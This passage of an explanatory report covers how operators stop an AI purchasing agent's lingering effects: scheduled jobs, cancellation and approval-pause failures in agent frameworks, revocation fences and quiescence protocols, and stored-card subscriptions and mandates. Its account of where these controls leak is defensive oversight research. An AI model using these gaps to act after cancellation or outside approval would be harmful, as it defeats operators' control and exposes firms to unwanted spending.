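Anyone who finds the job should delete both the job and its key. If the key is left, it will still work, and it may have been copied elsewhere. The job also has to go because it will start ordering again if a colleague gives it a new key.

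### End dates and permission checks

The scheduler could limit the damage from a job the operator never learns about. It could refuse to store a recurring job without an end date, or check before each run that the agent that created the job still has permission to act.

Scheduled jobs often lack an end date, partly because cron's format has no field for the year. Its five fields are minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, so a job set for 31 December runs every 31 December. GitHub and Managed Agents both use this format, and the schedule Anthropic documents for Managed Agents has a time and a time zone but no end date. ChatGPT has an end setting, although it is set to "Never end" in OpenAI's illustration of a recurring task. Jobs that run once are safer in this respect, since Claude Code turns them off afterwards and OpenClaw deletes them if they succeed. For a recurring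 script under plain cron, the author can add a first line that exits if the end date has passed.

For the hourly job, the options compare as follows, if the revocation comes at a random moment in each period.

| Safeguard | Average runs after revocation | Most runs after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Until somebody finds the job | No limit |
| A review every 90 days | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| An end date 30 days after creation or renewal | 360 | 720 |
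| A permission check before each run | 0 | 0, if the check sees the revocation before 10:00 |

The permission check looks far better, but only if it covers the right identity. A check on the service account would pass every hour for years, because nobody has revoked that account. The scheduler has to record which agent created the job and look up whether that agent still has permission. GitHub already checks before each run whether the actor's account is active, but a contractor's job survives because GitHub does not check membership of the organisation.

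Of these schedulers, OpenClaw has the most developed limits on a job's access. When an agent based on Codex creates a job, OpenClaw stores the job's access to apps and tools at that moment as an upper limit. At each run, it compares that limit with the current accounts, policies and approvals, so a job can lose access later but can't gain any. OpenClaw's *Automations* adds that a user's current role and account permissions still apply when a job runs. Some older jobs need an edit before they work this way.

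The check also has an important gap, because OpenClaw can run plain commands on a schedule without involving the model, and the limits on what the agent may execute don't apply to them. Only an administrator can create these commands, which makes a rogue one less likely. But removing all of the agent's tools doesn't stop a script that an administrator has already scheduled for it.

Approval by a person is another kind of fresh check. ChatGPT may pause a task until the user approves an action that sends a message or changes outside data, so a forgotten task that needs such approval would wait. Wanted tasks would wait too, which is why designers of unattended jobs try to avoid these pauses. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, Claude Code's scheduled jobs ran without approval prompts. By November, a second AI model normally decided whether to allow actions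 that would otherwise need approval. That model evaluates the action, and an order for cheap parts may look reasonable regardless of who set it up.

End dates have the opposite weakness, since they treat every job alike. A firm with 50 useful jobs and a 30-day limit would have to renew about 600 jobs a year, and the responsible employees would soon renew them without checking them. A job must also not be able to extend its own end date. OpenClaw has a suitable restriction for some scheduled runs, which can view or delete their own job but can't touch any other. In Claude Code, the command that creates scheduled tasks isn't available inside a cloud session, so a scheduled run can't use it to set up a successor.

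The two safeguards fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to use both for any job that spends money or changes records. The permission check stops the job within the hour if the operator has revoked the right agent. The end date stops it even if nobody has revoked the agent, or if the scheduler recorded the wrong creator. For a job that only writes a weekly summary, a yearly end date is probably enough.

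The firm also has to decide what the scheduler does when it can't reach the system that holds the permissions. If it runs the job anyway, anyone who can block that connection can keep a revoked job running. If it refuses, a short network fault stops every scheduled job in the firm, and the firm will be tempted to switch off the permission check. Skipping a price check for an hour does the purchasing firm very little harm, so its scheduler should refuse. A hospital might reasonably choose differently for a nightly job that prepares the morning's medication lists.

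## Work already under way when an agent is stopped

Deleting a scheduled job prevents future runs, but the purchasing agent may still have work in progress at 09:00. One of its tools may be halfway through sending an order, and another order may be waiting in a supplier's queue. The operator can ask for this work to stop, but the request may not succeed, depending on the software carrying out the work and how much is already done.

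### Cancellation is a request

When an agent uses a tool through the Model Context Protocol, its software gives each request an ID. To cancel a request, the software sends the tool's server a notification containing that ID. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes these notifications as "fire and forget", meaning the server does not acknowledge them. A draft on the protocol's site recommends that the server stop the work and send no response. The server may ignore the notification if it doesn't recognise the ID, has already finished, or can't cancel the request.

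If the work finishes anyway, the server may still send its normal result, but the draft advises the agent's software to ignore it. Software that follows this advice discards a message that would have shown the work was done.

According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Ruby library, the library sends a request and its cancellation over separate web connections, so the cancellation may arrive first. The server may then ignore the cancellation because it doesn't recognize the request ID, and could carry out the request when it arrives. The agent's program gets a "cancelled" error whichever message arrives first.

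The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors, lets the receiver decide whether to cancel a request. The receiver must answer the request either way, so the sender learns whether the work went ahead. The Agent2Agent protocol guarantees only an attempt to cancel.

Zhu and Wang point out that the effect of a cancellation depends on the stage the work has reached. A service can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed. A service that has accepted a task may have stored it in a queue that survives a restart. A running task may have passed credentials to other programs, and a nearly finished task may complete before the cancellation takes effect.

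Revoking the agent's credential does not stop an order that the supplier has already accepted. It may not stop a reservation either, because the supplier has set the goods aside and can complete the sale without hearing from the agent again.

### Actions that take effect after a cancellation or timeout

Cancellation can also fail inside the agent's own software. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks, the software developers use to build and run agents. For each test, Khan wrote a minimal workflow, decided in advance what would count as a failure, and recorded when an action took effect. The tests used no AI model, so a model's choices can't explain the results. Each result was the same in at least three computing environments.

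Khan tested cancellation in the five Python frameworks by starting a tool on a worker thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the main part) and then cancelling the run. In all five, the program reported the cancellation, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards because the framework had only stopped waiting for the thread, which kept running.

Tools written in Python's asynchronous style regularly hand control back to the framework, which can then stop them. Khan tested such tools in three of the frameworks, and cancellation worked in all three. It failed for asynchronous tools in LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt them. An operator who presses a stop button usually can't see which kind of tool is running.

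The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's framework rejected time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt, which is sensible because the developer learns of the problem before anyone relies on the limit. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action still took effect.

| Framework | Did an action take effect after cancellation? | After a timeout? | During an approval pause? |
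|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, on a worker thread | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on a worker thread | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes, on a worker thread | The timeout was reported only after the action | It has no pause before an action |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

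A late action of this kind can only be what the tool was already doing when the operator cancelled. Khan therefore ranks failed cancellations as less serious than failed approvals, though a single action can still place a large order or delete a whole folder.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that an interrupted job can resume without repeating it. Temporal prevented repeated steps, but a blocking tool still completed its action after a cancellation. The action stopped only when the tool sent regular heartbeats, short progress signals that Temporal also uses to deliver cancellations.

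### Actions that run during an approval pause

Five of the six frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action. Khan found that in all five, the pause stopped only one branch of the work. If the agent had started another action in the same step, that action took effect while the person was deciding, and a later rejection made no difference. A faster decision wouldn't have helped, because the action was complete before the framework could accept an answer.

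Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval step. LangGraph carried out all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval, but none of the 363 after it on the same path. A developer can therefore avoid this failure in LangGraph by placing the approval before the action it is meant to control, on the same path.

Khan then ran three tasks in LangGraph with four AI models, with 300 runs per model. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. Khan tested only approval pauses in these runs, so the results don't show how often cancellation fails.

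The 18% rate is little evidence of how often the problem occurs in everyday use. Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to trigger the problem, and built the workflow with the important action beside the approval step, where LangGraph always runs it. The runs therefore mainly measured how often a model requests two actions at once.

In a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not design, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of requests that included an action needing approval. None of these sets combined such an action with a harmless lookup, the pattern behind the 215 failures. GPT-4o combined two or more important actions in 9 of its 52 sets. Newer models may behave differently, and some tasks naturally involve two actions. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both actions together in all 500 runs.

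Khan also found 13 relevant incidents in the frameworks' public issue trackers. Two involve cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop, and in the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to the end after being cancelled or timing out. In six, paused runs repeated earlier work when they resumed. The other five involve several approvals pending at once, but none includes a report of an action taking effect while someone was deciding. The trackers can't show how common these failures are, partly because an operator may never notice a late action.

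### A fence outside the agent

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a fence that runs as a separate program. Before a tool acts, it has to send SoundGate a request that identifies the run and the action. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
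4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool goes ahead.

Suppose the operator cancels the purchasing agent's run at 09:00, but a worker thread keeps running and has an order ready at 09:01. The tool requests authorization from SoundGate, which finds the run on its list of cancelled runs and blocks the order. The thread may keep computing, but it can't have any further effect through that tool.

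Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, and no action took effect during a pause. In separate tests, SoundGate also blocked the late actions after cancellations and timeouts in every framework that had allowed them. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write (an action that changes something) in customer-service tasks that took more than half a minute. It let through all 20 legitimate writes in that test, but 20 is too few to rule out that it occasionally blocks one.

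All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. The code that connects a Python tool to SoundGate is 22 lines, but a firm has to find every tool that can change something. If a developer forgets one, that tool acts without any check, and the gap may go unnoticed.

Khan's stronger arrangement uses the operating system to block a tool's program from every network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody will probably investigate. Tools that act by writing to shared files need a separate restriction.

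### Proving that nothing more can happen

An operator who has sent cancellations to several companies needs to know whether any of them could still act. Zhu and Wang's September 2026 protocol is designed to answer this for one source of authority, such as the firm's permission for the purchasing agent. They use the word "quiescent" for a source that can cause nothing further at any of the services on an agreed list. The protocol works as follows:

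1. Stop new grants. Each source of authority has a version number. The operator's order raises it, say from 4 to 5, and the issuer then refuses to create, pass on or widen any permission under version 4. The same step fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already on their way between them.
2. Install fences. Each service starts refusing actions under version 4 at the point where it would otherwise accept them.
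3. Record earlier actions. Each service issues a receipt for every action under version 4 that it accepted before its fence was in place and that was still open when the order came or arrived later.
4. Account for messages in transit. Each message has its own ID, and the record of its sending must match exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
5. Combine the evidence. Each service signs a report, and a verifier checks that the reports are complete and agree with one another.

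Some actions may still get through after the instruction to stop, because the fences take effect later. Suppose the issuer stops new grants at 09:00:00 and the supplier's fence is in place at 09:00:05. An order that the supplier accepts at 09:00:03 stands, and the supplier issues a receipt for it, but it refuses an order that arrives at 09:00:06. Only the sequence of events at the supplier matters, so the two companies' clocks do not have to agree.

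The fourth step is necessary because the services' combined reports can be misleading even when each one is accurate. The supplier's sales system might report that it has passed on all its orders, and the warehouse that it has received none, while one order is still in transit between them. Counting messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

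The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and the evidence accounts for all earlier work and messages |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows work or a message that is still open, or an old action that a service accepted after its fence |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, and there is no known remaining work |

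Neither of the other two verdicts changes to "quiescent" just because time has passed. This is sensible, because a service that has stopped responding may still have an order in its queue.

### A worker with two sources of authority

Zhu and Wang's counterexample of a remote worker that serves two clients shows why the protocol tracks the authority behind each piece of work. Suppose the worker places orders for the firm's purchasing department under permission A and for its repairs department under permission B. The purchasing agent has reserved ten pumps and put a message to buy them in the worker's queue. The operator then shuts the agent down, but at 09:10 the worker picks up the message and tries to buy the pumps.

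Deleting the worker would also stop the repairs department's orders. Leaving it alone is risky too, because if it can present permission B for anything it does, the pump order may go through under the repairs department's name even though the operator has withdrawn permission A.

The protocol therefore records which permission each piece of work is using and which other permissions would be enough. The pump order uses A, so the supplier's fence blocks it, while the repair orders use B and continue.

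If permission A is withdrawn, the pump order can move to permission B only if B is still valid and sufficient on its own. To move the order, the system has to make a new authorisation decision, leave the order unchanged, and issue a receipt for the move. If the order needs both A and B, withdrawing A ends it.

Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases with expected outcomes, and the program matched all 17. Some of these are the runs already described, in which only a fence stopped the late action. The fence also held in two harder cases. In one, the system restarted after the fence was in place. In the other, a second process had read the records before the order to stop and tried to act on the outdated information. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to test it.

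The "suppliers" and "queues" in these tests were entries in the program's own records, and the researchers knew what should happen in each case. The results are good evidence that the program follows its design, but they don't show that a real supplier could do what the design requires of it.

Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent", provided nine assumptions hold. One is that the list of services is complete. If the firm leaves a service that the agent used off the list, the verifier could return "quiescent" while that service still has an order to fill.

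### Cutting one delegation and sparing the rest

Anyone deciding what to stop must first know which agents have lost their authority. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes a way to work this out when several agents share a helper.

Suppose a firm authorises a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Both delegate work to a document agent, which delegates some of it to a translation agent. The operator withdraws only the scheduling agent's delegation to the document agent. The document and translation agents still have authority through the billing agent, so neither should lose access.

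Many revocation systems would cut off both, because they remove everything below the withdrawn delegation. A system that covers only one company can make the opposite mistake. If the translation agent has no other source of authority but belongs to another company, the system may miss it and leave it connected.

VERA treats the delegations as a graph *G*, in which each delegation is an arrow *e* from one agent to another. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point by following the arrows, then withdrawing *e* should cut off exactly

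reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

These are the agents that had a valid route before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. In the example, this set is empty.

The calculation has to treat simultaneous withdrawals as a group. Suppose the operator withdraws the document agent's delegations from both scheduling and billing. If the system checks each withdrawal separately, it finds the other route still valid each time and cuts off no agents, even though both routes are gone. In tests on random graphs, combining the results of separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of the groups.

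Liu and colleagues recorded 500 runs of LangGraph workflows and replayed withdrawals on them. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid route, VERA kept the agent connected, while the method that cuts off everything below a delegation removed it. This result follows almost directly from how the two methods work, so it mainly confirms that the software implements the rule correctly.

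Liu and colleagues' data give some indication of how often agents share helpers in practice. In 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, they found 47 workflow graphs, 31 of which had at least one part with more than one incoming route. These routes show how the programs pass control between their parts, so they are only indirect evidence about permissions.

VERA assumes that any one valid route is enough, so it would give the wrong answer for an agent that needs approval from two departments. It also doesn't deliver the revocation to the services that have to enforce it. If the document agent itself is the problem, the operator should revoke all its authority, whatever other routes it has.

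An agent that keeps its authority may hold work from a source that has lost its authority. In the example, the document agent may have an unfinished job from the scheduling agent. VERA correctly leaves the document agent connected, but somebody still has to decide what happens to that job. Zhu and Wang's records of which permission each job uses would help them decide.

Bad information can spread even when no agent exceeds its permissions. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, tested a smart-home system in which a planning agent had given an assistant a faulty schedule for a desk lamp. When the alert came after the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the planner's output still let through 13 faulty lamp commands per run. Blocking every device stopped those commands, but it also stopped all 10 legitimate commands from an unrelated agent. AIRLOCK tracks which agents have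 read the faulty data and restricts only those, which stopped all 13 faulty commands and let the 10 legitimate ones through.

Zhan and colleagues also found that across seven other workflows, only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented was already in a queue when the alert came. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run, so clearing the queues would not have prevented them. This is a good reason to use a fence that checks each action as it happens.

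AIRLOCK is not always the best choice. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, simply blocking the planner's output prevented every faulty command and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. AIRLOCK also prevented every faulty command, but only 9 of the answers were correct.

### Services without a fence, and gates that fail

Some services offer no way to list or block an agent's pending work. Zhu and Wang prove that no outside check of such a service can be both reliable and complete. Suppose one supplier has no orders left from a firm's purchasing agent and another has one delayed order. If both give the firm the same information, the firm can't tell which one still has an order pending, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate".

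A firm that buys from ordinary suppliers would probably get this verdict often, because a single such service on the list prevents a "quiescent" result. The verdict is still useful if it identifies the service responsible, since an employee can then phone the supplier and ask about open orders. The protocol can also accept an expiry date as evidence, but only if the service enforces the date and it applies to any work that came from the original permission.

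If SoundGate is unreachable, tools have to refuse to act, as the purchasing firm's scheduler does when it can't check permissions. If a firm routes all its agents through one gate, an outage would therefore stop them all. Khan suggests dividing runs among several gates, which can work independently because no rule depends on more than one run.

A gate must also keep its list of the runs the operator has cancelled when it restarts. SoundGate normally holds this list in memory, so a restart could let a cancelled run act again. It has an option to save each decision to disk before replying, which raised the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds in Khan's tests. If part of the saved record is damaged, SoundGate will not start until someone repairs it.

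Khan also tested a version that keeps copies on three servers. After Khan killed the main server, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action that the first had released. All three ran on one computer, so the test shows little about servers in different cities. In a simulation with a 10-millisecond round trip between servers, each decision took about 21 milliseconds. That delay is small for placing an order, but it would add up for an agent that makes thousands of small changes.

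Fences at distant sites have a further delay because the order to block an action has to reach them first. At AIRLOCK's busiest site, one control command in a hundred was delayed by about 2.3 seconds or more. A lamp or a lock can respond sooner than that, so AIRLOCK estimates which commands will arrive in time and checks each device action again just before it takes effect.

### Actions that have already taken effect

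A fence cannot undo an action that a service accepted before the fence was in place. Zhu and Wang's "quiescent" verdict allows for such actions, as long as each has a receipt. An operator who gets that verdict at 09:10 may still receive ten pumps on Thursday because the agent ordered them before it was stopped.

Some actions have more than one stage, which gives the operator another chance to stop them. A card payment, for instance, may begin with an authorisation that sets the money aside, followed by a capture that collects it. SoundGate can check each stage and refuse the capture after a cancellation, but somebody still has to release the authorisation.

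Other actions can only be corrected afterwards, for instance by returning the pumps or asking for a refund. The receipts from Zhu and Wang's protocol would at least give the operator a list of what went through at the end. Correcting an action also requires authority. The purchasing agent can't cancel its order at 09:05 because the operator has just revoked the credentials it would need, so an employee has to contact the supplier.

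## Subscriptions and stored cards

The purchasing agent's monthly subscription will renew even if everything the operator revoked and cancelled at 09:00 has stopped working, because the seller charges the card using details it stored when the agent signed up. To stop the payments, the operator has to contact the seller or the bank that issued the card. Replacing the card often doesn't stop them, because the subscription moves to the new one.

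### Why the second charge does not need the agent

Suppose the agent subscribed to a database of parts prices for $40 a month. It entered the firm's card details on the seller's website, and the card issuer approved the first payment. The card industry calls this payment customer-initiated. *What is Visa's stored credential framework?*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com, tells sellers to mark such a payment to show they are storing the card details.

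The seller may store the card number or a network token, a substitute number that a card network such as Visa links to the real one. A network token is unrelated to the OAuth tokens that give the agent access to the firm's mail.

A month later, the second charge goes through in three steps:

1. The seller's billing software sends its own bank a request for $40, with the stored number or token and a marker that the charge is merchant-initiated. In December 2025, Visa published guidance on including the ID of the original transaction, which links later charges to the first.
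2. The seller's bank passes the request to the card network, which passes it to the card issuer.
3. The issuer checks the card's status and available credit, looks for signs of fraud, and approves the charge.

The agent takes no part in these steps, and none of them requires its API key or mail token. Visa defines a merchant-initiated charge as one made "without the active participation of the cardholder", and the seller can't authenticate the cardholder for it. Visa's *Improving Authorization Management for Transactions with Stored Credentials* (2017) explains that the charge relies on consent the cardholder gave earlier. If the operator withdraws the agent's authority inside the firm, neither the seller nor the card issuer will know.

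If the agent paid with one of Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, revoking the token also stops later charges. The operator can't revoke an ordinary card number in the same way once the agent has shared it.

### How a subscription moves to a new card

An employee who notices an unfamiliar $40 charge may report the card lost and request a replacement. The old number stops working, but card networks give sellers the new one through services called account updaters. According to Visa, the card issuer sends the new details to the updater, the seller or its bank requests the latest details before a charge, and the updater returns them. J.P. Morgan's *Account Updater*, a service for sellers, gets responses immediately for Visa and Mastercard, and the next day or a few days later for Discover.

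Visa's updater covers lost and stolen cards as well as expired ones. It also covers accounts that a bank converts to Visa from Mastercard, American Express or Discover, so a subscription may keep charging even after the card changes network. According to Visa, participation is highest in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Italy and Greece. Elsewhere, a replacement card is more likely to end a subscription, but only because the seller's next charge fails.

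With a network token, the seller may not need a new number. The network links the existing token to the replacement card, and the seller keeps using the token. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, describes this update in a guide as "automatic, without any involvement from the Cardholder" (quoted in Khwarizmi Lab's *Human-in-the-loop for Secure Digital Wallet Transactions*, 2024).

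Most customers benefit from this, since few want to lose phone service because a card expired. But the system can't distinguish a subscription the firm wants from one an agent left behind.

A card issuer can send Visa's updater a "stop advice" to keep it from giving a particular seller the new card details. The stop advice doesn't decline charges, according to Visa's *VAU Issuer Stop Advice API FAQs*. It takes effect the next day unless the issuer sets another date, and it doesn't apply to tokens, which the issuer has to deactivate separately.

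Deleting the card from a phone's wallet also doesn't reliably stop charges, because sellers can still submit them with the token deleted from the device. Marqeta (2026) lists an October 2026 change by Mastercard to simplify how such charges are processed.

### What each way of stopping a payment does

| Action | Who orders it | When it takes effect | What happens to the next $40 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
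| Lock the card | The cardholder, usually in the bank's app | At once | The issuer may well approve it |
| Replace the card | The cardholder, through the issuer | The old number stops at once | It may move to the new card |
| Close the card account | The account holder, through the issuer | When the issuer closes it | The issuer should decline it |
| Place a network stop order | The issuer, at the cardholder's request | From the next charge that matches | The network declines it |
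| Cancel with the seller | The customer | On the date in the contract | The seller should not send it |

Closing the account is drastic if the firm uses the card for anything else, and the issuer may still need to block recurring payments afterwards. Quavo, which makes payment-dispute software, describes a Visa stop order, intended for closed accounts, that cancels every recurring payment on an account.

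A stop order against one seller is usually better. With Visa's Subscription Manager, a cardholder can use the bank's app to pause a payment until the end of the following month or stop it for up to 60 months. When the seller next requests the $40, the network checks the request against the order and declines it. If the seller tries to collect the money without requesting authorisation, the network checks again and returns the transaction. The service is available only if the card issuer has enrolled, so the firm should check enrolment in advance.

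Operators could easily overlook some limits of stop orders. According to Visa's 2022 guide for card issuers, an order for an exact amount, such as $25.99, won't block the charge if the price changes. The standard duration is 13 months, so an order placed the day after a yearly subscription payment would block the next renewal but expire before the one after that. Issuers can have Visa extend an order automatically while the seller keeps trying to collect. They can also have Visa cancel orders that have blocked nothing for a set period, which could remove a yearly subscription's order before the next renewal.

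Replacing the card can undo a stop order, because the order is tied to the old card number. If the updater gives the seller the new number, the next charge may not match the order. To prevent this, Visa offers issuers a link between the updater and the stop-order service, and recommends that they use it. An operator who wants to replace the card and keep a stop order in place should ask the bank whether it has the link.

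Stop orders also usually do not block customer-initiated payments, according to *What is the Visa Stop Payment Service (VSPS)?*, another Checkout.com help page. An agent that is still running and still has the card details could buy from the same seller again. The operator therefore has to stop both the agent and the seller from using the card.

### What researchers found when they locked their cards

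The best evidence on card locks is *In Wallet We Trust*, a study by Anwar, Hussain and Raza presented at USENIX Security in 2024. They compared the policies of six large US card issuers and made test payments with their own cards and digital wallets. All six issuers blocked purchases with a locked physical card but allowed recurring charges to it. American Express, Chase and Discover also allowed one-time purchases through a digital wallet.

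The issuers deliberately allowed recurring charges to spare customers late-payment fees, and they said so openly. The restrictions stayed the same for as long as the lock was on, so leaving it on longer didn't stop these charges.

The researchers also reported three cards lost and ordered replacements. Wallets that already held the two credit cards, from American Express and Chase, could still make payments, even before the new cards arrived in the post. The third card, a Chase debit card, stopped working in the wallet. Three cards from two banks are too few to show how common this is, but the credit card results match the behaviour EMVCo's guide describes.

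Anwar and colleagues also found ways for a thief to exploit these policies, and reported them to the banks and wallet companies in April 2023. Chase, Citi and Google acknowledged that the attacks could work under certain conditions. When the researchers asked again in February 2024, Chase, Citi and Discover said the attacks were no longer possible. Chase said it had added fraud detection and limits on transactions, while the other two did not say what they had changed. Google was working with banks on the problems. American Express, Bank of America, U.S. Bank, Apple and PayPal had not replied.

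These replies are about theft and don't show that a card lock now stops genuine subscription payments. The banks had never presented it as a fault that those payments went through on a locked card. An operator should assume that they still do, unless the card issuer confirms otherwise.

Cardholders have better tools than they did at the time of the study. In March 2026, Visa announced an enhanced version of its Subscription Manager, which lets people see and cancel recurring payments in their bank's app, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives Banks Tools to Turn Subscription Chaos Into Loyalty*. But reissued cards still update automatically in wallets and get around older fraud controls, according to Javelin's *Card Account Updaters and Digital Wallets*.

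Unwanted subscriptions are common even without agents. RPC's *UK Government responds to consultation on new subscription contracts regime* gives an estimate of roughly 10 million in the UK. According to Subscription Insider, Mastercard attributes a quarter of its chargebacks (payments that a card issuer reverses after a dispute) to recurring charges that customers were trying to cancel or did not remember. Most of those customers had signed up themselves, but an operator looking for an agent's subscriptions may never have seen the sign-up page.

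### Ending the charge and ending the contract

A stop order prevents the seller from charging the card, but the firm may still owe the money. Visa requires cardholders to understand that its stop service doesn't release them from payments they have agreed to make. If the agent accepted a 12-month contract at $40 a month and the operator blocked the card after the third payment, the seller could still claim the other nine payments, $360 in total, by sending an invoice or passing the debt to a collector.

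Visa's guide tells cardholders to cancel with the seller before they stop the payments. That sequence makes sense when the next charge is weeks away, but if the charge is due tomorrow, the operator should place the stop order first and cancel the contract the same day. Defence Bank's *How do I stop or cancel an existing recurring payment* advises customers to contact the seller at least 15 days before the next payment and keep a copy of the request. If the seller charges the card anyway, the copy will help the customer dispute the charge.

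Cancelling a subscription can be difficult if the agent opened the account with the seller in its own name. The operator may need the agent's mailbox to reset the password, and renewal reminders will probably go there too. It's better to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox and have an employee read it for a year than to delete it right away.

### The law on cancelling subscriptions

Subscription laws are mostly written for consumers. The EU and UK rules below would help a person whose shopping agent took out a subscription, but the purchasing firm would normally have to rely on its contract.

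In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required sellers to provide a simple way to cancel. Cancelling would also have had to stop charges immediately, according to AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026). A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. That brought back a 1973 rule, which covers only prenotification plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In these plans, a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines.

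The FTC started again in March 2026 by asking for comments on whether to change the old rule. In the meantime, according to Jones Day (2026), the FTC relies on its general power against unfair practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which requires online sellers to get informed consent to recurring charges and provide a simple way to stop them. Some places go further, including New York City, which has required sellers since 1 October 2026 to make cancelling as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

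In the European Union, consumers can generally withdraw from an online contract within 14 days. Since 19 June 2026, sellers have had to provide an online withdrawal function throughout that period, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). Withdrawal helps if somebody notices the agent's purchase quickly, but not if a subscription goes unnoticed for six months.

The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. *EU proposal would require consent* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that sellers would have to remind consumers before a free trial becomes paid and get their active acceptance. A trial that an agent started and then abandoned would end without a charge because nobody would accept, but an agent that was still running might accept on the user's behalf. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12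 months after the law enters into force (*The Digital Fairness Act*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

The United Kingdom passed its subscription law in 2024, but its rules have not taken effect. They will require sellers to send regular reminders, make cancelling straightforward, and let people who signed up online cancel online, according to a minister's statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026). Consumers will also get a new 14-day cooling-off period when a free or discounted trial moves to a higher price, or when a contract of 12 months or more renews automatically.

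The draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* would cover only contracts made on or after 1 January 2027, so a subscription that an agent takes out before then would stay outside the new rules. Parliament had not yet approved the regulations as of 5 December 2026, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*.

Card networks have their own subscription rules, which probably help business cardholders too. *Payment Card Network updates for subscription*, a summary by the Canadian bank TD, lists a requirement that sellers offer electronic cancellation. If a plan bills less often than every six months, the seller must also send a notice three to seven days before the charge, which leaves enough time for a stop order if someone reads the notice.

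### Cards that limit what a seller can collect

A firm can set a limit in advance by giving the agent a virtual card, which is a card number with no physical card. The idea is older than AI agents. *Breaking the Target* (2017) describes one-time numbers that Bank of America and Citibank offered to hide customers' real card details from sellers.

A single-use card works for one payment, so it suits a one-off purchase or the first month of a trial. The issuer declines the second charge, and the seller will probably suspend the service. A merchant-locked card works for repeated payments to only one seller, so it suits a subscription the firm wants to keep. The firm can usually add a spending limit and a date when the card closes.

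Suppose the firm issues a merchant-locked card for the $40 subscription, with a limit of $50 a month and a closing date that allows 12 payments in all. The operator cuts off the agent after the third payment and doesn't find the subscription. The most the seller can still collect is

(12 − 3) × $50 = $450,

or $360 if the price stays at $40. A limit of $200 on the card's total spending would be tighter. The first three payments would have used $120 of it, leaving $80, enough for two more charges. With an ordinary card, the payments could continue for years, and anyone with the number could also use it elsewhere.

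The sum is correct only if the issuer enforces the limits on every charge and doesn't issue a replacement after the card is closed. The firm should ask whether the issuer sends new details for virtual cards to account updaters, and whether the limits apply when a seller skips authorisation. The limits don't reduce what the firm owes under the contract, and they don't apply to money a seller collects directly from a bank account.

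Issuing a separate card for each subscription also gives the operator a list of the agent's subscriptions, so they don't have to search old statements. At 09:00, the operator can close every card on the list and then write to each seller to cancel.

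## Bank debits and payment mandates signed for agents

Closing the purchasing agent's cards doesn't stop payments made directly from the firm's bank account. The agent may have given a supplier permission to collect money from the account, or told the bank to send the supplier money every month. The operator has to stop either one through the bank, and the deadline for stopping the next payment may have passed before 09:00. Users can now also sign payment permissions designed for agents. These can set tight limits on amounts and sellers, but some don't specify how a user would revoke them.

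### Who starts the payment

With a direct debit, the payee starts each payment. The payer agrees to a mandate, and on each due date the payee's bank requests the money from the payer's bank. The amount can vary, as it does on an electricity bill. With a standing order, the payer's bank stores an instruction to send a fixed amount on set dates, and the payee doesn't have to request it.

A standing order is easier to end because the payer's own bank holds the instruction. But like the agent's nightly job, it keeps running after the agent's login is revoked, so somebody has to delete it.

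In a direct debit, the payee holds the mandate and keeps requesting money, and the customer's bank decides whether to pay. If the customer cancels only with the payee, the payments continue unless the payee updates its billing system. If the customer tells only the bank, the bank can refuse the requests, but the payee may keep sending them, so it's safest to tell both.

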